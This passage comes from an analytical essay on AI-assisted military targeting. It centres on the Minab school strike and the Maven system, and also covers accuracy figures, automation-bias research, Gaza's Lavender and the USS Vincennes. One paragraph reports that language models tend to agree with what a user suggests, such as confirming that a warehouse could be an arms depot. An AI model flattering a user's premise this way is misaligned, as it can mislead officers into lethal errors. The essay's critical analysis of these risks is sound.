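In June and July, reports about the lost note and the bypassed warnings changed the story. Albergotti had written that analysts either overlooked subtle changes in the satellite images or failed to add what they knew to the database. It now appeared that at least one analyst had noticed the changes. Albergotti had also thought that reviewers with outdated information "would have had little reason to doubt" the target. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders had a clear reason, because someone had told them the information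 was old. These reports still blamed people, but they put more of the blame on commanders and the Pentagon's databases.

In September, a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review brought AI back into the explanation. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarized it for a newsletter that is openly hostile to the Trump administration. The headline is misleading because the Pentagon has not publicly blamed AI, and in Erfan's own summary the officials cited overreliance on AI alongside outdated intelligence and the staff cuts. The officials said an order for an extensive assault had come in the last days of February, which left much less time than usual to finalize targets. Maven condensed hours of building and checking target lists into minutes. No civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site.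 Some Central Command personnel had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but Maven did not.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. But after the strike, it added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it and flag errors that human reviewers missed. Erfan takes this as a tacit admission, though Palantir could equally have been responding to a need its customer had discovered. Either way, the additions show that such a check was technically possible within months of the strike.

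The Pentagon's account might resolve many of these questions. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* reports that an officer from outside Central Command submitted the investigation's findings to the command in April. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quoted Admiral Cooper as saying in May that the inquiry was "coming to an end". In July, Cohen's sources said that Central Command was letting only a handful of officers see the material, and that leaders had never ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows such a strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and attributed the delay to failures going back many years. Trump told Fox News that month that he did not think there could be "a conclusive report". After an American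 missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

Until the report appears, nearly everything known about the causes comes from anonymous officials, many of whom presumably work for the organizations under investigation. Intelligence officials have reason to stress the commanders' haste, while commanders have reason to stress bad data, and both might find it convenient to blame software.

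### Did AI mistake the school for a military building?

Some evidence might suggest it did. Maven had proposed targets before the war, and in September Bloomberg reported that the school site was one of its recommendations, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Planners also added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and one of The Washington Post's sources did not know whether the school was among them.

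The evidence against AI having caused the strike is much stronger. The building was a deliberate target, and the analyst's 2019 note and the repeated reviews make it very likely that the building had been in the files for years. Its label was correct until Iran converted the building. According to The New York Times, the DIA passed the outdated label to Central Command, whose officers used the agency's data to create the coordinates.

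Maven could still have recommended the site, because it draws on existing databases as well as new imagery. If it took the entry from the DIA's files and showed it to a planner, the software repeated a human error. That would be consistent with both Bloomberg's report and the officials' statements in March. There is no public evidence that computer-vision software classified the school as military, or that a language model generated a false reason to attack it.

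AI might have affected when the site was hit. If Maven ranked it highly, that could have put it among the first day's strikes, before anyone had time to reconsider. But the Guard's navy was one of the main American targets, and a naval base close to the Strait of Hormuz would probably have been near the top of any target list.

### Did speed remove the checks?

This claim has better support, but the mistake predates the rush. The military had about seven years, from 2019 to early 2026, to correct one entry, and it reviewed the building more than once in that time. The analyst's tool was also not linked to the target database, and a slower war would not have changed that.

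The rush may have deprived the military of its last chance to find the mistake. Three people familiar with the vetting process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been vetted again because of the operation's speed and scale. Another said the number of targets could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts at Central Command. CNN's sources said the decision to bypass the warnings contributed to the strike.

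It is harder to establish how much of that rush was due to AI. People gave the order to prepare a huge assault at short notice, and people decided to ignore the warnings. Commanders have rushed before without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. Their mistake was much like the one in Minab, but it happened at a far slower pace.

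On the other hand, Maven made preparing targets so much faster that commanders could more easily agree to strike 1,000 in a day. Without it, they might have had to postpone some of the older targets or start with a shorter list. This is a reasonable inference, but nobody has shown that the school would have been among the targets left out.

The best evidence that AI, and not just haste, contributed to the strike is the report that some personnel expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence. Some officers in Minab may have relied on the program for a check it was not built to do, much as the Belgrade planners relied on the CIA to have checked. Palantir's denial is compatible with this, since the software could have worked as designed while its users believed it did more. The episode supports Hehir's first charge, that governments do not understand the AI they deploy, better than the Iraqi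 strikes she cited do. However, the claim is anonymous, refers only to "some" personnel, and does not show that the officers who approved this target shared the belief.

Bloomberg's report is also hard to reconcile with CNN's. CNN's sources said the target-development platform displayed warnings about old data, whereas Bloomberg's sources described a system that gave no warning. They may have been talking about two different programs, in which case the alerts in one perhaps never reached the people using the other. Or Maven may have passed on a general notice about old data without flagging Minab specifically. If the officers saw no warning, their mistake was to trust the software too much, but if they dismissed one, more trust in the software might have saved the school.

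Former officials similarly told O'Connor in November that, in the war as a whole, the AI systems had largely done what they were programmed to do, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

### Would better AI have caught the mistake?

Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because software can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel and search far more public information than a team of analysts. Even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Some targeting experts made a similar case to the Los Angeles Times. They suggested automatically checking targets against services such as Google Maps and having a person review anything odd.

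Such a check would probably have flagged this building, since the new walls, the painted playground and the website could all have been found. Albergotti also wrote that reviewers usually asked for computer-vision analysis only after they had noticed something strange. At Minab, either nobody noticed anything strange or the concerns of anyone who did never reached the target list. Automation could remove this weakness by running the comparison on every target, whether or not anyone was suspicious.

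But the military already had the information. An American analyst had found the changes seven years earlier, and the commanders reportedly had a warning that their intelligence was out of date. A better detector would have produced another warning, and the same people would have had to act on it under the same time pressure. They would probably have taken it more seriously if it had been specific. A notice that data is old might apply to hundreds of targets, so heeding it could delay the whole operation. A notice that one building appears on public maps as an elementary school would be much harder to set aside, and heeding it would mean dropping only one target.

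The claim that AI would have done better also compares an imagined system with the real one, Maven, which was in use when the mistake got through. Shanahan has more reason than most to defend the technology, but he told the Post that getting current and accurate data into the model is the biggest challenge. He also said that anyone who expects AI to "magically solve the fog and friction of war" is lying. A system that started from the DIA's label could have quickly confirmed the error.

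The military seems to have accepted Albergotti's argument anyway. Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Neither Central Command nor Palantir has published how many bad targets the new checks catch or miss.

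## How accurate are AI targeting tools, and what did governments know?

Hehir accuses governments of putting AI into warfare "without fully understanding its accuracy, limitations, or consequences". The US military did measure how well Maven recognized objects, and by 2024 it had found that the software performed worse than human analysts. The military seems to know much less about how often AI contributes to mistakes in real strikes. After an airstrike in Iraq killed a student, a military spokesperson could not tell journalists whether AI had helped choose the target.

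### Three ways to get a target wrong

In the earlier example of a missile launcher beside a warehouse, computer-vision software might make a recognition error and draw its yellow box around a water tanker instead of the launcher. A stale database record, like the one in Minab, might still list the warehouse as an arms depot five years after a furniture company moved in. A language model summarizing the intelligence might mention an intercepted phone call that never happened, an error researchers call hallucination.

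Engineers test recognition software on images that people have already labeled and count how often it matches the labels. A high score isn't evidence that the records are current or the summaries true. Software with a perfect score could have recognized every vehicle at the Minab naval base while the database still listed the school next door as military. A high score also doesn't establish that an attack is lawful. If a crowded clinic is beside a correctly identified launcher, an officer still has to weigh the expected harm to the patients.

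Writers often conflate these errors. The Arab Reform Initiative, for example, cited Maven's low recognition scores when discussing Minab, though it noted that nobody had reported a technical malfunction there.

### The 60 percent figure

The best-known accuracy figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad conditions. A 2024 article on Nordot specifies that the task was identifying a tank from various kinds of imagery, and *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* says the analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps. Livingstone (2026) repeated the figures during the war in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*.

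Accounts disagree about what the bad conditions were. The Nordot article cites snow, while *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (Airwars, 2026) cites deserts whose appearance changes with the weather. Snow is more likely, because Maven's training data was skewed toward deserts. Katrina Manson said in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that when Russia invaded Ukraine, the algorithms were not adapted to snow or tanks. Engineers then gathered new satellite images and retrained the algorithms overnight, so the lowest score may reflect a weakness the military has since reduced.

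The meaning of "60 percent correct" is also unclear. Ultralytics, which makes computer-vision software, distinguishes in its documentation between recall, the share of real objects that the software finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are right. Suppose the software scans images containing 100 tanks and draws 75 boxes, 60 of them around tanks. Its recall is 60 percent and its precision is 80 percent. The 15 wrong boxes might get a civilian killed, whereas the 40 missed tanks are a problem for the army that wants to destroy them. The Nordot article's wording sounds more like recall. If so, the figure is a poor measure of the danger to civilians, and under either reading it does not mean that 40 percent of the targets American forces struck were wrong.

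Precision also depends on how rare the real targets are. If 100 of 10,000 vehicles are launchers, software that finds 60 percent of the launchers and mistakes only 1 percent of the other vehicles for launchers will produce 60 correct detections and 99 false ones. The rarity of targets might help explain why two accounts of Maven's early months differ so much. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a report of about 80 percent accuracy a week into combat trials in the Middle East. But according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were incorrect.

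A military can have good reason to use software that scores below its analysts, because the analysts cannot look at everything. If they find 84 percent of the tanks in the images they check, but only have time for a tenth of the images, they will find about 8 of every 100 tanks. Software that finds 60 percent but searches all the images will find 60. A paper from West Point's Modern War Institute (2026) describes this tradeoff, in which algorithms can beat people at scale "but not necessarily in accuracy". The tradeoff is only acceptable if somebody competent then checks what the software found.

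The software's confidence ratings are a poor substitute for that check. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting system, separate from Maven, was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 percent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

### Is there anything newer?

No more recent accuracy score for Maven appears to be public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs the computer-vision part of Maven, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that Maven's successes include improving its models to "meet or exceed human" performance, but it gives no numbers there and does not describe the test. The agency does evaluate at least some of its software. In 2025 it accredited two models, including one in Maven, using formal criteria and a standard "model card", according to MeriTalk's *NGA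 Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*.

Officials have been more willing to give figures for speed and scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, the agency's director said that the delay in producing detections had improved by 80 percent in a year. In written testimony to Congress in May 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief said that Operation Epic Fury had changed the question from whether AI-enabled warfare works to how to extend it to three million users (Stanley, 2026). By September, more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

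Many of those users will want Maven to do more than recognize objects, and each use needs its own test. During exercises in late 2023, Central Command tried an AI engine that recommended the order of attack and the best weapon. Schuyler Moore, the command's chief technology officer, said in Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* that such systems "frequently fell short" of humans. Maven's weapon recommendations may well have improved by the Iran war, but the public has no score for comparison.

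### The hallucinated assessment

A partly hallucinated intelligence assessment, like the one Hehir imagines, would be harder to catch than a recognition error. An analyst can look at a misplaced yellow box and see a water tanker inside it. But suppose an officer asks a language model to summarize 40 reports about the warehouse, and the summary turns a truck that arrived at night into a missile truck, with the correct date and coordinates. Nothing in the summary would look wrong, so someone would have to check the original report to find the mistake, and the summary was meant to save people from reading the reports.

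Language models invent facts. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cited the HalluLens benchmark, on which leading models hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. When asked about things that do not exist, they made up answers up to 94 percent of the time. These numbers are a weak guide to Maven, because HalluLens tests general factual knowledge, and a model summarizing documents it has been given is probably less likely to invent facts than one answering from memory. The benchmark also dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. The wide range of results suggests that a military's choice of model matters a great deal.

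Manson also said that models' answers tend to agree with what the user suggests. An officer who asks whether a warehouse could be an arms depot may be more likely to get a yes. Developers can make a model check its answer before displaying it, but Manson said that much depends on how far the military has built in such guardrails. She doubted that the military was relying heavily on the models' strategic advice.

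Anthropic has said it lacks confidence that Claude would work "reliably or safely" in support of lethal autonomous warfare. Claude's role in Iran was decision support, which that warning does not directly cover. Hehir's example is realistic, but it could happen only if the model invented something, the invention affected the decision, and nobody checked the source. HalluLens addresses only the first condition, how often models invent things. No strike in Iran is publicly known to have resulted from text invented by a model.

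### The strike in Al Qaim

The best evidence for Hehir's charge comes from an earlier campaign. On February 2, 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets at seven sites in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that had killed three US service members in Jordan. Later that month, Moore told Bloomberg that machine-learning algorithms had helped narrow down the targets. She said the military used Maven to find possible targets, not to verify them, that a human checked every step involving AI, and that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off".

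One of the strikes hit a parked car in Al Qaim, in western Iraq, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few meters away. His brother Anmar told Airwars that it took the family two days to gather his remains.

The military admitted civilian harm, but its reports give different death tolls. CJTF-OIR's *Quarterly Civilian Harm Report* (2024), from the US-led task force fighting ISIS, attributed two civilian deaths to that night's strikes near Al Qaim and al-Mayadeen, in Syria. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025) lists only one, a man in Al Qaim, and does not explain the change. The unit involved had not visited the site or interviewed witnesses. The family received a condolence letter dated January 2025, but Anmar said they received no money from the US.

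When Airwars and The Independent asked in March 2026 whether AI had caused the error, a Central Command spokesperson said an investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes that Moore had described. If that is true, the investigation's finding is very weak evidence that AI was not used, because files that do not record the use of AI would contain no indication of it.

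Hehir mentions only the second answer. She could have strengthened her point by including both and noting that the military had publicly credited AI with helping to find that night's targets. But AI may have had nothing to do with al-Rawi's death. He was standing beside the car, so he could have been killed even if the software had identified it correctly or played no part in choosing it.

### What a missing record hides

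To calculate how often AI-assisted strikes go wrong, an investigator needs to know which strikes used AI and which of those went wrong. Suppose a military carries out 1,000 strikes, 600 of them with AI's help, and mistakenly kills civilians in 20. If 12 of the 20 were AI-assisted, the error rate is 2 percent with or without AI. If 18 were, the rate is 3 percent with AI, six times the 0.5 percent without it. Neither an investigator nor the military can tell these cases apart from files that contain only the 20 mistakes. Even with complete files, the comparison would be fair only if the two groups of targets were similarly difficult.

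Under Pentagon policy since December 2023, assessments of civilian harm should "identify and document the causes". Airwars has reviewed hundreds of these assessments and found none that examined the technology used to select the target. Keeping a record of AI's role seems feasible, since the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already has a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. For Iran, a label showing only that AI was used would be too crude, because Maven was involved in so much of the campaign. The record would have to show whether software found the target, ranked it, summarized the intelligence or only assigned the aircraft.

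Records of this kind may not be enough for the newer systems. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September that small changes in the input to statistical AI can substantially change its output, and that investigators may struggle to reconstruct why a complex system made a recommendation. He urged officials to consider whether a system's decisions can be audited (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

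### Testing before deployment

The Pentagon's DOT&E office oversees operational testing of major weapons and other large programs. These tests are meant to show whether a system will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its technical specifications, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from POGO, a watchdog group that opposes the cuts. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and stopped it from hiring contractors. He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

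A separate Pentagon directive from 2023 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its requirements for Maven, which suggests targets to people, are less clear. However, General Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps when it used Maven to help Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system.

Seven weeks before the war, the Pentagon adopted a strategy that treated testing as a possible obstacle. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. Under the strategy, a primary criterion for future purchases is whether the latest models can be deployed within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth named test and evaluation among the barriers he was "blowing up", according to Air University's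 *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

This supports Hehir's argument better than anything she cites on accuracy, though it applies more to language models than to computer vision. Maven's object recognition had been through years of exercises and operations before Iran. A language model that the Pentagon replaces every few months needs new tests each time, because the earlier results don't cover the new model. Kane and Chaudhry, who favor faster adoption and think many of the old barriers should have been removed, wrote that the Pentagon had not expanded its evaluation capacity to match. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 called for reliable and controllable AI but assigned no office or money to ensure it. There is no public evidence that the board waived a test for any tool used in Iran.

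### What outsiders cannot see

Defenders of the Pentagon can fairly reply that outsiders are judging it without seeing its evidence. Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests for years, and even its budget is classified. Publishing the conditions in which the software fails would help anyone trying to hide a launcher from it. The classified evaluations may be recent and thorough, and may show much better performance than the 2024 scores, and Hehir cannot rule this out.

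Some people who worked on Maven also believe it would reduce mistakes. One told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken a shot that killed friendly forces in 2011, and another thought that better AI on drone feeds would have saved the ten civilians killed in Kabul in 2021. During one early raid, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. These accounts are reasons to test the software against people under the same conditions, and the Pentagon may have done so in secret.

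But secrecy does not explain the spokesperson's answer about Al Qaim, which was that the military had no way of knowing. The spokesperson could have declined to discuss classified methods instead. Someone in the 18th Airborne Corps, which was responsible for the strikes, may still have the data and never have been asked for it. If no one does, the information isn't in the classified files either.

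## Can people check targets as fast as AI proposes them?

People could probably have checked targets at the pace of the Iran campaign, given enough staff and time, but there is no public record of how long reviewers had. Hehir argues that people cannot keep up, and blames automation bias, overload, a bias toward action and the loss of skill. Researchers have tested automation bias on future army officers, and a naval disaster in 1988 is a well-documented case of overload. There is much less evidence for a bias toward action or the loss of skill.

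### Seventy-two seconds per target

Suppose an army meets the goal Probasco described, a thousand decisions an hour, and 20 people share the reviewing. Each person would review 50 proposals an hour, which leaves 72 seconds for each one. In that time a reviewer could confirm that the yellow box surrounds a launcher, but could hardly find out whether the file on the building next to it is five years out of date. If two people had to examine each target, they would have 36 seconds each. These numbers are hypothetical, and the 20 people in the Army's exercises ran a whole targeting cell, so they were not all reviewers.

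The real pace of strikes in Iran was much slower than that. Twenty people working around the clock could have spent almost 29 minutes on each of the 1,000 targets that American forces hit on the first day, and about 85 minutes on each at the campaign's average rate. They would have had less time in practice, because reviewers also have to examine the targets they reject. Still, the number of strikes alone does not prove that checking was impossible.

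Feldstein told O'Connor in November that operators have "exceedingly small" windows for making sure a target is military, and that "mistakes will be made" as a result. He did not say how short the windows were.

As a second hypothetical example, suppose that 10 percent of the software's proposals are wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors. Out of 1,000 proposals, 100 are wrong and reviewers miss 20. Out of 10,000, they miss 200, even though they are just as good at catching errors. If the extra work makes them hurry and they catch only 50 percent, they miss 500, which is 25 times as many as they missed with 1,000 proposals.

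The rise from 20 to 200 is enough to support Hehir's claim about scale. Her claim that speed makes human checking ineffective also relies on the further rise to 500, so it depends on whether reviewers actually get worse.

The software's error rate might also rise during a campaign as real targets become rarer. By July, Admiral Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted".

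### Automation bias among West Point cadets

Automation bias can lead to what psychologists call errors of commission, in which a reviewer accepts wrong advice from the software, and errors of omission, in which a reviewer overlooks a problem because the software gave no alert. If officers did rely on Maven to flag old intelligence about Minab, they made an error of omission.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested for errors of commission. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians of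 similar age and education, from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. Those percentages are of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. The researchers' statistical model estimates that when the AI was wrong, cadets switched about 8 percent of the time and civilians about 18 percent. The cadets' resistance to bad advice is encouraging for defenders of human review.

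The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 percent of trials, and concludes that distrust of algorithms ("algorithm aversion") was much more common than automation bias. The 45 percent figure is probably far too high. The researchers counted anyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice. They say they included only trials in which the AI had contradicted that answer, but their total of 516 trials for the cadets is about what one would expect if they had included every easier round with AI advice. If they did, many of the cadets counted as rejecting correct advice had already given the correct answer.

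The experiment was also easier than checking targets in a war. The cadets gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which probably made it easier to disagree. An officer reviewing a list from Maven sees the software's answer first. The cadets also judged ten aircraft rather than hundreds of targets over a long shift. The design could not measure errors of omission.

The cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of trials) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 percent). That is sensible if the description is true, but an officer who wrongly believes that someone has tested Maven for stale data would make a mistake by reasoning the same way.

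Better software might make reviewers worse at catching errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in a medical informatics journal that found people made more automation-bias errors when the software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an upgrade halves the error rate in the earlier example, from 10 percent to 5, but reviewers relax and catch only half of the errors instead of 80 percent. Out of 1,000 proposals, 25 errors would get through, compared with 20 before the upgrade. Nobody has shown that this happens in targeting, but the possibility is a reason to test the software and its users together.

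### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Hehir's claim that operators in Gaza spent "mere seconds" on each approval probably comes from +972 Magazine's report on Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. According to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database, one source said that officers normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. The source said officers often acted as a "rubber stamp", although the army knew that the system made errors in about 10 percent of cases.

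Moffett (2026) writes in *Faster, not wiser* that Lavender reportedly produced a database of some 37,000 potential targets. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review the whole database in about 206 hours. If 10 percent of the entries were wrong, 3,700 people were listed by mistake, though the military did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

Israel disputes much of this. The IDF, Israel's military, called it "completely false" that Lavender and The Gospel autonomously select targets or that it uses them to carry out unlawful strikes, and described them as tools that help analysts cross-reference intelligence. In a Washington Post story carried by the NZ Herald, it said that, if anything, its AI tools had "minimised collateral damage". The denial about autonomous selection does not settle how long officers spent on each target, because they could approve almost everything that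 a purely advisory system suggests.

Kahn and colleagues also think that the early reports of approval within seconds were "likely incorrect". Citing later reporting by the Post, they write that the military's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. They make this point in a footnote, without discussing the evidence. Human Rights Watch (2024) could not document when and where the military used such tools. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concluded that the military seemed to be using AI more for speed than for accuracy, but that outsiders could not fully verify the reports without access to the systems. Hehir should therefore have written that officers reportedly spent seconds on each approval.

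Even if the report is accurate, it is weak evidence of automation bias. +972 reported that the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence. An officer who only checks that the target is male will never catch a man whom the software has wrongly marked as a militant, even if he spends 20 minutes on the check instead of 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues argue that if an army's procedures require people to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders, not with operator bias. More review time would have helped little in Gaza unless the army had also changed what it told officers to check.

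### Overload on the USS Vincennes

Cognitive overload means having more information than one can process. Militaries had this problem long before today's AI. In 2010, the US Air Force was worried about "swimming in sensors and drowning in data", according to Newcastle University (2026).

In one of the best-documented cases, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz on July 3, 1988, killing 290 people. The ship had Aegis, a computerized combat system that tracks many aircraft at once. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, one of its guns had jammed, and its captain was also directing two other warships. The airliner took off from an airfield that Iran's military also used and flew toward the ship. The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of the possible threat, according to the Los Angeles Times'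 *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

Scholars disagree about whether too much or too little trust in Aegis contributed to the disaster. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) calls automation bias a primary cause. She writes that Aegis mislabeled the airliner with a fighter jet's icon and that the crew fired despite contradictory data. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its output, which would make this a case of algorithm aversion.

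The official inquiry supports neither account. In a review included in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and had never been advertised as able to. A crew member detected a signal that Iranian F-14 fighters used and announced that the plane was an F-14. The signal may have come from another aircraft, because the crew member's equipment was still set to the area around the airfield. One officer suggested the plane might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 label. Crew members then reported that the plane was descending, although the ship's data showed it climbing.

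The crew therefore trusted a colleague's label and misread accurate data. The inquiry thought that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role, which fits overload better than either scholarly account. The displays made things worse because officers had to look back and forth between them for vital information. The military was judging itself, and the chairman put most of the blame on Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that he had first told the public, wrongly, that the plane was diving and outside its air corridor.

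The chairman thought it was "impossible in the heat of battle to double check every piece of data", which supports Hehir's view of what people can do in a few minutes. But the captain of the Vincennes could not choose how much time he had, because an unidentified plane was approaching at five or six miles a minute. Commanders planning to bomb a naval base or a factory usually set their own schedule, and a short review is mostly a result of it. They could allow more time or strike fewer targets.

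### Action bias and Ukraine's points

Action bias is the tendency to act when it would be better to wait. Hehir says AI targeting is causing it but doesn't describe any evidence. Some psychological research suggests that people might instead favor inaction. According to Kahn and colleagues, studies have consistently found that people blame others less for harmful inaction than for equally harmful action. That should make an officer hesitate before a doubtful strike. But military rules can encourage action. Before the Vincennes disaster, the US had told its commanders in the Gulf that they did not have to wait to be shot at before responding.

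Rewards can also encourage action. Hehir describes game-like interfaces that set high quotas for hits and award points that earn units more weapons, but she doesn't say which militaries use them. She probably means Ukraine, whose officials say their ePoints program is the only one of its kind. The program started in 2025, and its designers borrowed from video games.

Ukrainian units earn points for killing or incapacitating Russian soldiers and for destroying equipment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). They must support each claim with at least two videos, and can spend their points on drones in an online government marketplace. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency* lists roughly six points for a soldier and up to 50 for a mobile rocket launcher. A soldier was later worth 12, probably because Ukraine doubled the reward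 in the fall of 2025. The current values are classified.

The program gives units points for reconnaissance, logistics and evacuation missions as well as for killing, with a bonus for innovative uses of unmanned systems. More than 400 units have joined, and they have ordered over 500,000 drones with their points, according to *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

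Hehir is right that units can earn weapons by hitting targets. But she presents the point systems as part of AI decision-support systems, while ePoints is mainly a way to reward and supply units. It awards points after a strike, based on video evidence. Its known link to AI is that officials use the verified strike data to train AI models, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026). Ukraine has a national goal of 50,000 Russian losses a month, but it is unclear whether individual units have quotas.

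The program suggests that rewards can change what people aim at. Six months after the points for hitting soldiers went up, Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that "it paid off", and reported over 35,300 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded in March 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent. Russia had also pulled its equipment back from the front and was sending small groups of infantry forward, so Ukrainian pilots would have had more soldiers to aim at even without the increase in points.

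Similar rewards would probably be more dangerous in a campaign like the one in Iran. Ukrainian drone pilots mostly attack soldiers in a wide strip along the front, but an analyst who earned points for each building on a target list would have a reason not to look too closely at a building next to a naval base.

### Loss of skill

Hehir also writes that people who rely too much on AI suffer "cognitive atrophy" in both military and civilian work. She gives no example from targeting. An analyst who stops reading raw intelligence could plausibly get worse at it, but this is the least supported part of her case.

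A more immediate danger is that fewer people will learn the work. Targeting was already a neglected career, and software like Maven lets a much smaller staff do the same job. An officer who has never built a target file by hand may not know what a bad one looks like. In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) want AI to shrink military headquarters, but they warn that cutting too much expertise would make a headquarters less able to cope when its network fails or it loses a section chief in a crisis.

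### What happens to the time AI saves?

AI's defenders reply that it can give people more time to think. In a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI system produced plans of action in under a minute, and evaluators rated 97 percent of them viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. Richards and Arrington add that the vendor had cleaned and organized the data beforehand and that the test lasted only two weeks. One of the operators called the AI's output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. The test measured the ability to make workable plans, which is a different skill from noticing that a target is a school. Still, a staff that saves 18 minutes on a plan could use that time to check its targets.

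AI can also find information that people would never have seen. American officers cited by The Decoder say human analysts can examine at most 4 percent of the intelligence that militaries typically collect. A report that a building has become a school could easily be in the other 96 percent. But Colonel Yishai Kohn, a planning chief at Israel's defense ministry, described a different benefit: "Many potential missions simply never happened because the manpower didn't exist". If militaries use the saved labor to carry out those missions, reviewers will have more targets to check and no more time for each.

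Some of AI's speed gains don't make targets harder to check. AI cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to American aircrews over Iran from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. A false warning might send a pilot on a detour, which is less serious than the civilian deaths a false target might cause. Patricia Brennan, the Air Force officer who wrote the analysis, welcomes the faster kill chain but argues that human analysts must still know when to question the machine's recommendations.

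Matthew Fecteau, an Army officer who works with AI, rejects the idea that anyone approves strikes in seconds without meaningful review. In Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), he writes that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the strike and commanders decide. He describes how the process should work but gives no figures for how long the steps took in Iran. He also shares part of Hehir's concern, warning that people may increasingly "validate model logic rather than independently challenge it".

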